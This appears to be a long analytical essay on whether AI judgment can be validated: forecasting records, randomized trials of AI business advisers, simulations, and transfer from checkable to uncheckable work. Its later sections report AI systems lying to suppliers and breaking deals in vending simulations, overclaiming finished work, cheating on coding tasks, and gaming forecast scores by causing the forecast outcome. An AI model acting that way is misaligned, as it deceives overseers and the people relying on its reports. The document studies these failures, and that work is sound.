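Gan also found that white-collar occupations with more producing work had slower job growth between 2019 and 2025 but faster growth in average wages. Lower-paid workers may have left first, which would raise the average wage even if nobody got a raise. Selection among workers, as well as among tasks, can therefore make pay a misleading measure of the value of work.

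Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink come closest to comparing checkability with pay. They used language models to rate 17,951 O\*NET tasks and gave zero to any that require a physical body. The models scored the others from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how objectively someone can verify the result and how quickly feedback arrives. They then combined the scores into an index from 0 to 100 and linked the index to about 94 million job records.

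| Group of workers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Lowest-paid tenth | 34.2 |
| Eighth tenth, counting from the lowest-paid | 42.7 |
| Highest-paid tenth | 39.0 |
| Entry-level | 37.0 |
| Mid-level | 42.9 |
| Executives | 34.2 |

Scores for ease of checking rise with pay for most of the range and fall only near the top, so better-paid work is not steadily harder to check. Across occupations, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found no clear relationship between these scores and salary once they allowed for seniority. The results were almost the same for jobs in October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI is unlikely to have created this pattern by removing jobs.

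Two results support the critics. Executives have the lowest average score of any seniority level, and occupations where language models could save a lot of time but reinforcement learning would be difficult pay an average of $122,970, compared with $93,783 across all jobs. However, chief executives make up nearly half of the positions in these occupations and account for much of the pay difference.

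The index has two faults, which bias the link between pay and difficulty of checking in opposite directions. The models were told to consider the stakes implied by a job, which may have lowered executives' scores and made the link look stronger. But dishwashers score zero because their work is physical, even though it is easy to see whether a plate is clean. A score based only on ease of checking would be higher for many low-paid jobs and might fall as pay rises.

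The task scores are public, so other researchers could compare the verification ratings alone with pay. They would first need to rate the physical tasks, which make up 44 percent of the tasks with valid scores. They would still be using pay as a proxy for the value of delegating.

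## Do short-range forecasting records predict long-range judgment?

A short-range forecasting score may be a poor proxy for long-range judgment. A company might score its strategist on six-month forecasts about Brazil when it wants to know whether to trust her about the next ten years. The score is useful for this only if people who forecast well over months also judge well over decades, and very few researchers have waited long enough to test that.

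### Forecasts that took 25 years to come due

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes.

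On nuclear weapons, specialists had a mean Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else (lower is better). On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference too small to show that either group was better. As the forecast period lengthened, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

Forecasts about nuclear weapons give some support to relying on short-range records, because the specialists who forecast more accurately than others over five years still did so over 25. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, found that their lead grew with the horizon. Given one country that went nuclear within 25 years and one that didn't, specialists would rate the first as more likely to do so about 97 percent of the time, and the others would 89 percent of the time.

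But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status, and all three were obvious candidates. A company's market can change much faster than a country's borders.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Their average answers were as follows:

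| Within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Specialists have the better score so far, but a lower probability always scores better when the event doesn't happen. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, where lower is better. The two groups gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years, so knowing which was more accurate over 25 years doesn't help anyone choose between them on the longer questions.

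### Why older predictions teach so little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it hard to learn much from the many older predictions available. He was working for a grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, that wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. Many predictions were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast of "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000 could mean a single universal vaccine or the wide use of several. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises ever checked the results.

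Even a precise score can be uninformative. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a set of 18 predictions, of which 13 (72 percent) proved right. If most of the predictions were easy, a simple rule might have done better.

Modern tournaments avoid these faults but rarely cover long horizons. In the Good Judgment Project, most questions had horizons of one to six months. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, an online discussion of Muehlhauser's review, reproduces his account of an unpublished graph from the project. The project's superforecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as they were 125 days before, while ordinary forecasters did little better than chance at 375 days. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods.

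A commenter pointed out that such graphs are hard to interpret, because a question about whether something will happen by a certain date changes as the date approaches. Suppose an earthquake has a 50 percent chance of happening within a year and is equally likely on any day. After 11 quiet months, the chance that it will happen in the last month is about 6 percent. A forecaster can then be much more confident without being any better at predicting earthquakes.

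### Whether accurate forecasters see the long run differently

Researchers can get an earlier answer by checking whether people who forecast well in the short run hold different views about the long run. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts questions about nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other threats, some looking as far ahead as 2100. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between accuracy on those 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

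The more accurate forecasters did not lean towards one view, as they should have if short-run skill were a good guide to the long run. This is only mild evidence against relying on short-run skill, because a sample of 169 people could easily miss a true correlation of 0.1. The participants were also too similar in skill for a good test. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, while members of the public scored 1.82 below the typical participant. Individual participants failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, which suggests that skill could make little difference on many of the questions.

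The overall score also hid a large difference between topics. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, while experts on AI gave 24.6 percent. Someone choosing whom to trust about AI might therefore prefer the experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were also more pessimistic about AI's long-run dangers.

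Optimists did better on a different score from the same tournament. Because nobody could check the forecasts for 2100, participants also predicted one another's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 percent, while those who did it worst put it at 7 percent. This may be because people who understand the other side's arguments become less worried. But if most superforecasters gave low estimates, an optimist who assumed that everyone agreed with her would also predict her colleagues well.

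The result also doesn't hold everywhere. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about the prospect of conscious computers, tested roughly 50 correlations between people's skill at predicting their peers and their other answers. Four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

People who disagree about the long run may still make similar short-run forecasts. They can agree on next year's benchmark scores, for example, but disagree about how much those scores matter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses 421 people's forecasts for that year. Those who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Even within a single year, skill didn't carry over well from one kind of question to another. The typical forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40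 percent and the result was 40.7, but the typical forecast for three AI companies' combined annualized revenue was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion.

### How many questions a record needs

Before asking whether a record predicts anything else, a company needs to know that it isn't luck. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability and another is always 10 percentage points too high. The second will have a worse Brier score by 0.1², or 0.01, on average. On questions as uncertain as a coin toss, the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the company needs

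((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.1 ÷ 0.01)² = 784 questions

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed, to 3,136. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a spring 2026 tournament with 297 scored questions, enough to detect a gap of about 0.016.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about a single crisis are not. If Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, oil prices, shipping insurance and naval deployments would all rise. A forecaster who guessed right about the strait would do well on every question that depended on it because of that one guess.

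Suppose the company asks 28 questions about each of 28 crises, which makes 784, and the score differences within a crisis have a correlation of 0.3. The questions are then worth only

784 ÷ (1 + 27 × 0.3) ≈ 86 independent ones

Asking more questions about the same crises would hardly help. The company would need at least 235 crises to learn as much as it would from 784 independent questions, however many questions it asked about each crisis.

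The same problem affects the nuclear forecasts from 1988 and 1997. The statistical test comparing specialists with the other forecasters treats 126 combinations of country and period as independent. But each country appears at three overlapping horizons, most appear in both years, and Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 followed India's. The specialists' lead is therefore less certain than the statistical test suggests.

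### Predicting and deciding

Failing to think of an option can do more harm than a bad forecast, and it won't show up in a forecasting record. Suppose a city is choosing between two flood defences, one worth $50 million to it and the other $60 million. Perfect forecasts would lead the city to choose the better one, which is worth $10 million more. If moving a power station uphill would be worth $100 million but nobody has thought of it, the city misses out on another $40 million even though its forecaster has a perfect record.

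The most important questions may also be impossible to score. Muehlhauser noticed that researchers write forecasting questions very carefully, while his own colleagues often wrote vague ones. Haste was part of the problem, but so were the factors that mattered most to a grant. Stating them precisely was often close to impossible or far too much work. A funder might care whether a grant would make a young field more rigorous, but end up scoring a forecast of how many papers the field would publish.

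A decision also depends on what people want. Two advisers with identical forecasting records might agree that a dam has a 90 percent chance of ending the floods and will force 400 families to move, but disagree about whether to recommend it. No outcome would show which of them was right.

### Why a conditional forecast doesn't show a cause

As with the plan to enter Brazil, a conditional forecast can confuse the effect of a choice with the reasons for making it. Sometimes the outcome itself prompts the choice. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of a board considering whether to dismiss Elon Musk from Tesla. Forecasters might rightly expect a lower share price if the board dismisses him, because a falling price could prompt the board to act.

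The forecasts can even rank the options wrongly. Dynomight imagines a market in two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, with a 59 percent chance that it is heads. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. Traders should pay more for B even though A is the better coin, because they expect to learn which side B lands on. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and they will get their money back.

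The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using such markets to make decisions, accepts that the price of B is misleading. But he argues in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias occurs only when new information arrives after the price is set but before the decision is made. An organisation can avoid this by deciding immediately after the market closes and by letting people with inside information trade.

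This is a good answer for a planned decision with a fixed date. It is less helpful if the board can learn something in private before it votes, or if its choice reveals what else it intends to do. Conditional forecasts for options the company rejects are also never scored, so an AI that is accurate about every option its company takes could still be very wrong about the rest. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes being correct about the condition that occurs from being correct about conditions nobody will observe.

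Random choice solves the problem of hidden reasons. *When are time series predictions causal?* (2026) sets out conditions, including forms of random assignment, under which the difference between two predictions equals the average effect of the choice. Suppose a company flips a coin to choose between two options in 5 percent of its decisions, and scores only the forecasts for those decisions. If the better option is usually worth $20 million more, the coin flips would cost the company an average of $500,000 per decision, because they would lead to the worse option in 2.5 percent of all decisions. The company would also have to make 15,680 decisions to get 784 scored forecasts. This could work for adjusting prices in an online shop, but hardly for choosing which countries to enter.

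### When the score decides who gets authority

These limits matter more if AIs are allowed to make decisions because they have good forecasting records. Developers would then train their systems to raise their scores, and some ways of doing that have little to do with judgment.

A bot can improve its forecasting score by never giving extreme answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in an autumn 2025 survey of bot makers, capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum was the feature that best separated the stronger winners from the weaker ones, with a correlation of 0.48. A cap is sensible for an overconfident bot, since Metaculus's scoring heavily penalises near-certain forecasts that turn out to be wrong. But a bot that never goes below 2 percent would give the same answer for a chemical plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding and for one with a 1 in 50 chance, even though a company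 choosing between the two plants would need to know the difference.

Choosing the top scorer also rewards luck. The Metaculus tournament had 173 bots. Suppose they were all equally skilled, and each one's score on a question varied independently around the average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 297 questions, the best would still beat the average by about 0.016. A company that gave the winner authority without testing it again on new questions would be choosing it for its luck.

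An AI with influence could also improve its score by changing the outcome. Suppose a respected AI publishes a forecast of whether a bank will fail. If the forecast is 2 percent, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 2 percent. If it is 99 percent, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance becomes 99 percent. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the expected Brier score is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.020, for the first and 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.010, for the second. Lower scores are better, so training an AI only to minimise its score would favour the forecast that causes the run.

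This problem gets worse as the AI gains authority, since a system that runs a company can often make its own predictions come true. For example, it could forecast modest sales and then steer the company towards them. Its record from a tournament, where it had no power over events, wouldn't show whether it would do this.

### Surprise questions, longer horizons and scored reasoning

The company could make the score harder to game by collecting forecasts on thousands of topics and, once the AI's training was complete, choosing at random which to score. Developers then couldn't prepare for particular topics. But the company could still score only questions whose answers become known in time, and an AI can distinguish a question about next month's inflation from one about the world in 2050. The AI could learn to be careful only with short-range questions.

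Questions with longer horizons would be closer to the judgments that matter. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a newer panel with forecasts out to 2030 and 2040. Such a record could be valuable for judging human forecasters, but an AI system that made a ten-year forecast today would be obsolete before anyone could score it, and its successors might not share its strengths.

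Long horizons can also distort what forecasters report. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) suggests that forecasters who care more about early rewards will overestimate risks. Suppose an engineer thinks a bridge has a 10 percent chance of collapsing within 20 years. If it collapses, it will typically do so about five years from now, and her error will count then. If it stands, her error won't count for 20 years. If she discounts the future at 5 percent a year, she minimises her expected discounted error by saying 19 percent. The paper found only slight distortions, but most of its forecasts were short-term, and it predicts larger distortions over longer periods.

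The remaining possibility is to score the reasoning now instead of waiting for the outcome. Some of this is easy. If someone gives an event a 10 percent chance of happening in the next five years, and the risk stays constant, she should give it

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

over 25 years. A forecaster who says 15 percent should be able to explain why the risk will fall. Tetlock and colleagues found that people's long-range forecasts usually rose less than this rule implies, and that the proliferation specialists came closest to it. An AI could follow the rule perfectly, however, and still be badly wrong about the first five years.

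Judging the substance of an argument is harder. The 2022 tournament gave people four months to discuss their reasons and rewarded them for explanations that improved other participants' forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. If an AI had joined the discussion and persuaded everyone, the organisers would still have had to wait until 2100 to find out whether it was right.

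## Can strategic and policy advice be tested by its results?

Researchers can also test an AI's advice without asking it for forecasts. They give the AI adviser to a random half of a large group of decision-makers and compare the two halves' results months later. They don't have to judge any single piece of advice or know what one firm would have earned without the AI. If the groups are large enough, talent and luck even out between them, and any remaining difference in profit is probably due to the adviser. The difficulty is finding enough decision-makers who face similar choices.

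### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI business adviser on 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Their businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food joints, and the typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. In 2023 the researchers gave 322 of the owners access, through WhatsApp, to an adviser based on GPT-4 that answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 received a standard business guide. Giving both groups something made the comparison fairer, because owners who receive help may exaggerate their profits to please the researchers.

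Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed the owners four times and combined their weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index. The effects below are in standard deviations of that index.

| Owners | Effect of the AI adviser | 95% confidence interval | Rough equivalent in profit or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No clear change |
| Below-median performance before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly 10% lower |
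| Above-median performance before the trial | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | About 15% higher |

If profit moved in line with the index, the average result is consistent with anything from a 7 percent fall to a 17 percent rise in profit. The comparison between weaker and stronger owners is more informative. Otis and colleagues planned it before they saw the results, and the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. But the evidence that stronger owners gained is weak by itself.

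In 2024 the researchers thought the split arose because weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version later published in *Management Science*, instead attributes it to which suggestions the owners chose to follow. For example, an owner might receive one suggestion to cut prices, which would hurt the business, and another to rent out new gaming accessories, which would help it. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers wrote that what mattered was whether an owner could tell good advice from bad.

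If this is right, the trial measured the combined judgment of GPT-4 and the owner. It didn't test delegation, because the owner always made the decision. It also suggests that many people are poor at checking individual pieces of business advice, even when the decisions are small and concern their own shop.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the trial is a poor guide to the value of advice from current models. Two months is also a short time to judge a strategy. If the adviser persuades an owner to spend 10,000 shillings on equipment that earns her an extra 1,000 a month, she will be 8,000 shillings worse off after two months but 14,000 better off after two years.

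### How many firms a trial needs

Profits vary so much between firms that a useful improvement is easy to miss. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a change, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a trial needs

firms in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of profit ÷ change in profit)²

If the standard deviation of profits equals the average, detecting a 5 percent change takes about 6,300 firms in each group (2 × 7.84 × 20²). Otis and colleagues report that the Kenyan owners' monthly profits averaged 19,550 shillings before the trial, with a standard deviation of 23,420, which raises the number to about 9,000 per group.

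Repeated surveys reduce the number of firms a trial needs by averaging out good and bad months. Suppose a firm's profits in any two surveys have a correlation of 0.5. Three surveys before the trial and four after it, as in Kenya, would cut the requirement from 6,300 firms to about 1,600. Trials also need far fewer firms to detect large effects. In Uganda, researchers paired some small businesses with volunteer marketers, and profits were 35.8 percent higher than in the control group, according to Market Business News' *Marketing mentors helped Ugandan small businesses grow in a field experiment*. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 120 firms in each group, and 136 firms in the Ugandan trial had a marketer.

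Whether the larger trial is worth running depends on how many people will use the adviser. At $50 per firm, a trial with 12,600 firms would cost about $630,000. A 5 percent gain is worth about $6 a month to the average owner in the Kenyan trial, so no single owner could justify that cost. But the same gain across a million such users would add about $72 million a year in profit. The trial is therefore cheap relative to the gain when one adviser serves many similar firms. A multinational that wants to know whether an AI gives it good advice has no large group of similar firms to share the cost with.

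### Trials since 2025

Some newer trials report much larger gains, though they don't all test advice. *Mapping AI into Production*, a 2026 working paper by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, describes a trial with 515 high-growth startups. Every startup received technical training and access to advanced AI models. A random group also received case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Compared with the control group, that group found 44 percent more uses for AI, especially in product development and strategy, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

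This is good evidence that knowing where to use AI can be very valuable. But both groups had the AI, so the trial compares two kinds of human instruction rather than having AI advice with not having it. The revenue gains were also largest in the top tenth of firms. If half the startups saw the case studies, the top tenth of that group is only about 26 firms, and a few exceptional successes could change the average considerably.

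Routine decisions are much easier to test, because a single company can randomise across its customers. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, by Fang, Yuan and colleagues, describes experiments in which a large online retail platform added generative AI to seven parts of its service. The effects on sales ranged from zero to 16.3 percent. With a million customers in each group, a platform could detect a 2 percent change in sales even if the standard deviation of spending across customers were five times the average.

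Results are harder to trust without random assignment. Small sellers on a Chinese platform who adopted its AI tools had monthly sales 51.6 percent higher than similar sellers who didn't, according to Market Business News' *Shared AI tools were linked to higher sales for small online sellers*. The researchers matched the two groups and adjusted for remaining differences, but sellers who were about to expand anyway may have been more likely to try the tools.

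Other trials avoid noisy profit data by measuring other outcomes. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that students who practised with simulated AI colleagues received higher marks for their business plans. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026) describes a trial in Tanzania that splits 1,200 business owners evenly into four groups, which receive a voice-based AI adviser, digital training, both or neither. The trial measures financial literacy, borrowing and business skills after six months. It could reliably detect only profit changes of at least 23 percent, so it makes sense to measure what the owners learned, although an owner who has learned a lot about loans can still take out a bad one.

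A trial in Uganda comes closer to what critics would want. Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, registered sales and profits as main outcomes for an AI tool that entrepreneurs were due to use from November 2025 to November 2026. A year is long enough for some strategic choices to produce results, but AI companies will have released several new generations of models by then.

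### Predicting the results of social experiments

A government often has to choose a policy before anyone can run a trial. If an AI had a good record of predicting the results of real trials, the government could ask it how a trial of the policy would turn out.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports that models predicted the results of 276 economic experiments with 78 percent accuracy. The predictions were less reliable on questions involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known papers, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data. This is less likely with unpublished studies. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), a review, cites research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in unpublished studies,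 often more reliably than human experts.

The economist Eva Vivalt took more precautions in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* She used the plans that researchers register before they run a study, and chose 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026. The models had no internet access and answered 1,459 questions about effect sizes. GPT-6 Astra's training data ends in April 2026, so Vivalt tested it only on the 862 questions from papers released in May or later.

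Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a simple rule that predicts the average effect found in the other papers. If the outcome is whether someone finds a job, and about half of people do, these errors are roughly 2.7 and 4.1 percentage points. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the 80 percent ranges contained between 75 and 83 percent of the results.

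To check for leaked results, Vivalt searched for earlier mentions of the findings in talks, abstracts and the press, and asked the models to report any result they remembered. The models reported none from the papers she kept, but did recognise some from papers she had already excluded, so asking them can detect at least some leaks. She also removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had predicted best, and the models still beat the simple rule on the rest.

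Astra's median error is still large for some decisions. If the standard deviation of profits equals their average, a 5 percent change in profit is 0.05 standard deviations, which is about the size of that error. An AI this accurate could help a government tell a very effective business programme from a useless one, but it couldn't replace the trial with 12,600 firms. Vivalt's questions may also have been unusually easy. Only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions drawn from the plans remained after matching and screening, and researchers who write detailed plans may run more predictable studies.

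A model can also imitate people convincingly without predicting how a policy would change their behaviour. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. The training improved its match to the distribution of people's answers in new studies by 26 percent. But *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that realistic answers don't show that a model can predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose 50 percent of people support a tax, and 54 percent do after reading a leaflet. A model that predicts 50 percent for both groups is close to right about each but misses the leaflet's effect entirely.

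### From an experiment to a national policy

Vivalt could score her forecasts because each question named a treatment, a group of people and an outcome, and a study later measured that outcome. A minister who asks which policy to adopt hasn't yet specified the treatment, the group or the outcome, and there will be no control group to compare her country with.

Even with the same good forecasts, a cautious government and a bold one could choose different programmes. Vivalt ranked the treatments by their expected effect and again by an optimistic estimate, which the true effect had only a 10 percent chance of exceeding. Switching rankings replaced 21 to 40 percent of the treatments in the top tenth, depending on the model.

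A policy can also work differently when everyone gets it. Suppose that in a small trial, job coaching raises the share of unemployed people who find work from 40 to 50 percent. If six in ten of those extra jobs would otherwise have gone to someone else, coaching every unemployed person in the country would raise that share by only about four points. An AI that correctly predicted the trial's ten-point gain would score perfectly but could still give the minister a bad recommendation.

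Researchers can test for this by randomising whole places instead of individuals. In a 2013 study, Bruno Crépon and colleagues varied the share of young unemployed graduates offered job-placement help across 235 local labour markets in France. Those who received help were more likely to find stable work, but partly at the expense of those who didn't. Such trials can bring an employment policy much closer to a fair test, though few governments are willing to assign policies to cities at random.

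### Businesses run by AI

Researchers can repeat a simulation as many times as they can pay for. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, created by Andon Labs, in which an AI runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It sets prices, orders stock, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. The score is the average over five runs. If a model's profit varied by 30 percent between runs, five runs per model could reliably distinguish two models only if their average profits differed by more than 50 percent. Detecting a 5 percent difference would take about 560 runs per model, which researchers could do without recruiting any real businesses.

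In a version reported in August 2026, three models ran competing vending machines in a simulation and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

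This simulation is closer to strategy than a forecasting question is, since each model had to predict the moves of rivals that were also predicting its own. But the designers had already chosen what business to be in, and an AI can succeed by learning how the simulated customers behave. Dishonest conduct that could bring a real company fines and lawsuits also raised profits in the simulation, so a company that chose its AI by this score would be selecting for dishonesty as well as commercial skill.

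In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude run a small real shop. The shop lost money at first because of mistakes and discounts that customers exploited, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). Its results later improved. The companies could measure results easily in such a small shop, but they couldn't tell which change had helped, because they had only one shop and had introduced a newer model, new instructions, extra tools and new roles together.

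Running a real shop can also involve choices that can't be judged by sales figures. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks news about companies, reports that another Andon Labs agent, Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on one event to gain exposure. An accountant can measure the loss but would struggle to say whether the exposure was worth it.

Simulations can also test advice whose results would take decades to appear. A study described in MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) simulated people from age 22 to 90 who followed advice from ChatGPT 5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. The advice was closer to economists' theory of saving than real people's behaviour is, although the models adjusted spending poorly after a change in income. The simulation can show whether someone who follows the advice reaches retirement with savings, but it can't show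 whether she should have spent more at 30 without assuming that the theory is right.

### Decisions that no trial reaches

Some strategic decisions can be tested even though they seem too rare. A chain with 400 shops can try a new pricing strategy in 200 of them, chosen at random. If profits vary between shops by 30 percent of their average, the chain could reliably detect a change of about 8 percent. The trial would slow the chain down and reveal its plan to rivals, but it would provide a fair comparison before the whole company commits.

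Countries rarely have this option, and there are too few of them for a trial to reliably detect modest improvements. Suppose 20 governments agreed to a trial in which ten, chosen at random, followed an AI's advice on economic policy for a decade. If average growth over a decade varies between such countries with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the trial could reliably detect only an improvement of at least about 2.5 points a year. Advice that raised growth by half a point a year would be very valuable, but the trial would probably not detect it.

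Competition creates a different problem, because advice that helps a few firms may be useless once everyone has it. Suppose a town has 100 cafés, each with 100 regular customers. If ten cafés follow an AI's advice and each attracts 20 customers from the other 90, the ten will have 120 customers each and the rest about 98, so a trial would show an advantage of 23 percent. If all 100 followed the advice, they would be competing for the same 10,000 customers and might gain nothing. Researchers can avoid this error by testing the advice on whole markets. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which pairs of sellers competed, and access to an AI adviser alone had no clear effect on market prices. But a country has only one market for electricity or mobile phones, so researchers have no other market in that country to compare it with.

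Decisions are hardest to test when they change the conditions under which people later judge them. In 1984 the United States broke up AT&T, which had run most of its telephone system. Long-distance calls became much cheaper, but fibre-optic cables were also spreading, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the break-up. The break-up also affected which companies existed, what they invented and what customers expected from a telephone. If an AI had recommended it, economists could still disagree about whether the advice was good.

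## Does good work on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones?

If nobody can ever judge a decision like the break-up of AT&T, an AI's record on other work may be the best evidence of how well it would make such decisions. That record is useful only if skill and honesty carry over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. If they don't, the record could lead people to trust an AI that works well only where someone can check.

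Suppose an AI is equally likely to be diligent or bluffing. A diligent AI does real work on every task, while a bluffing AI does real work only on checkable tasks and produces work that merely looks finished on the rest. Either would pass 500 checkable tasks out of 500, so a perfect record would leave the chance that the AI is diligent at 50 percent. But suppose a bluffing AI sometimes misjudges which tasks can be checked, and so fails one checkable task in 100. It would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing all 500, and a perfect record would raise the chance that the AI is diligent to about 99 percent. A good record on checkable tasks is therefore informative about uncheckable ones only if an AI that bluffs on the uncheckable tasks also sometimes fails the checkable ones.

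Either skill or honesty may carry over to uncheckable tasks without the other. An AI that writes poor strategies is much safer to use if it admits its doubts than if it sounds certain.

### What training on checkable work could teach

A model trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of mathematics problems may learn to split a problem into parts, notice contradictions and abandon dead ends. These skills would also help it decide on a merger or a tariff.

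But the model may also learn to produce work that only looks finished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, suggest two ways this could happen. The grader may reward a convincing report of finished work because it can't tell the report from the work itself. Or the training tasks may be so easy that the model always finishes them. Training then never separates finishing a task from saying it is finished, and the difference appears only when the work becomes long or tedious.

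Suppose a model can finish only part of a task. A grader gives 0.6 points for an honest report of partial work and 1 point for a claim of success, but 0 if the grader catches that the claim is false. Claiming success earns more on average unless the grader catches at least 40 percent of false claims. Automated tests might catch 95 percent of them in code, while a person skimming a market analysis might catch 10 percent. The same training would then reward the model for reporting partial work honestly when it writes code, but for falsely claiming success when it analyzes markets.

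OpenAI has said that its model o3 made false claims because graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. Cheating can also spread from one kind of work to another. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave more broadly. Standard safety training removed the misbehaviour in tests that resembled a chat, but the improvement did not carry over when the models worked as agents.

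### Greenblatt's account of oversold work

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a heavy user of AI, reported in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't. This happened mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard to check with a program.

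For example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rebuild a program so that users could interrupt it while it was running. The AI wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old code. In its summary, the AI described the leftover functions as a way of keeping the program compatible. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

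He usually got a truthful answer when he asked directly, and he doesn't think the AIs were deliberately sabotaging his work. He suspects they learned these habits because developers graded hard-to-check tasks badly during training. Asking a second AI to review the work helped, but the first AI's write-up sometimes misled the reviewer too.

The essay relies mostly on Greenblatt's own experience using AIs, along with other people's impressions. He expects the problem to be more common in his use because he gives AIs unusually hard tasks and lets them work alone for long periods. He often couldn't tell whether an AI was cutting corners or wasn't capable of the task. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less.

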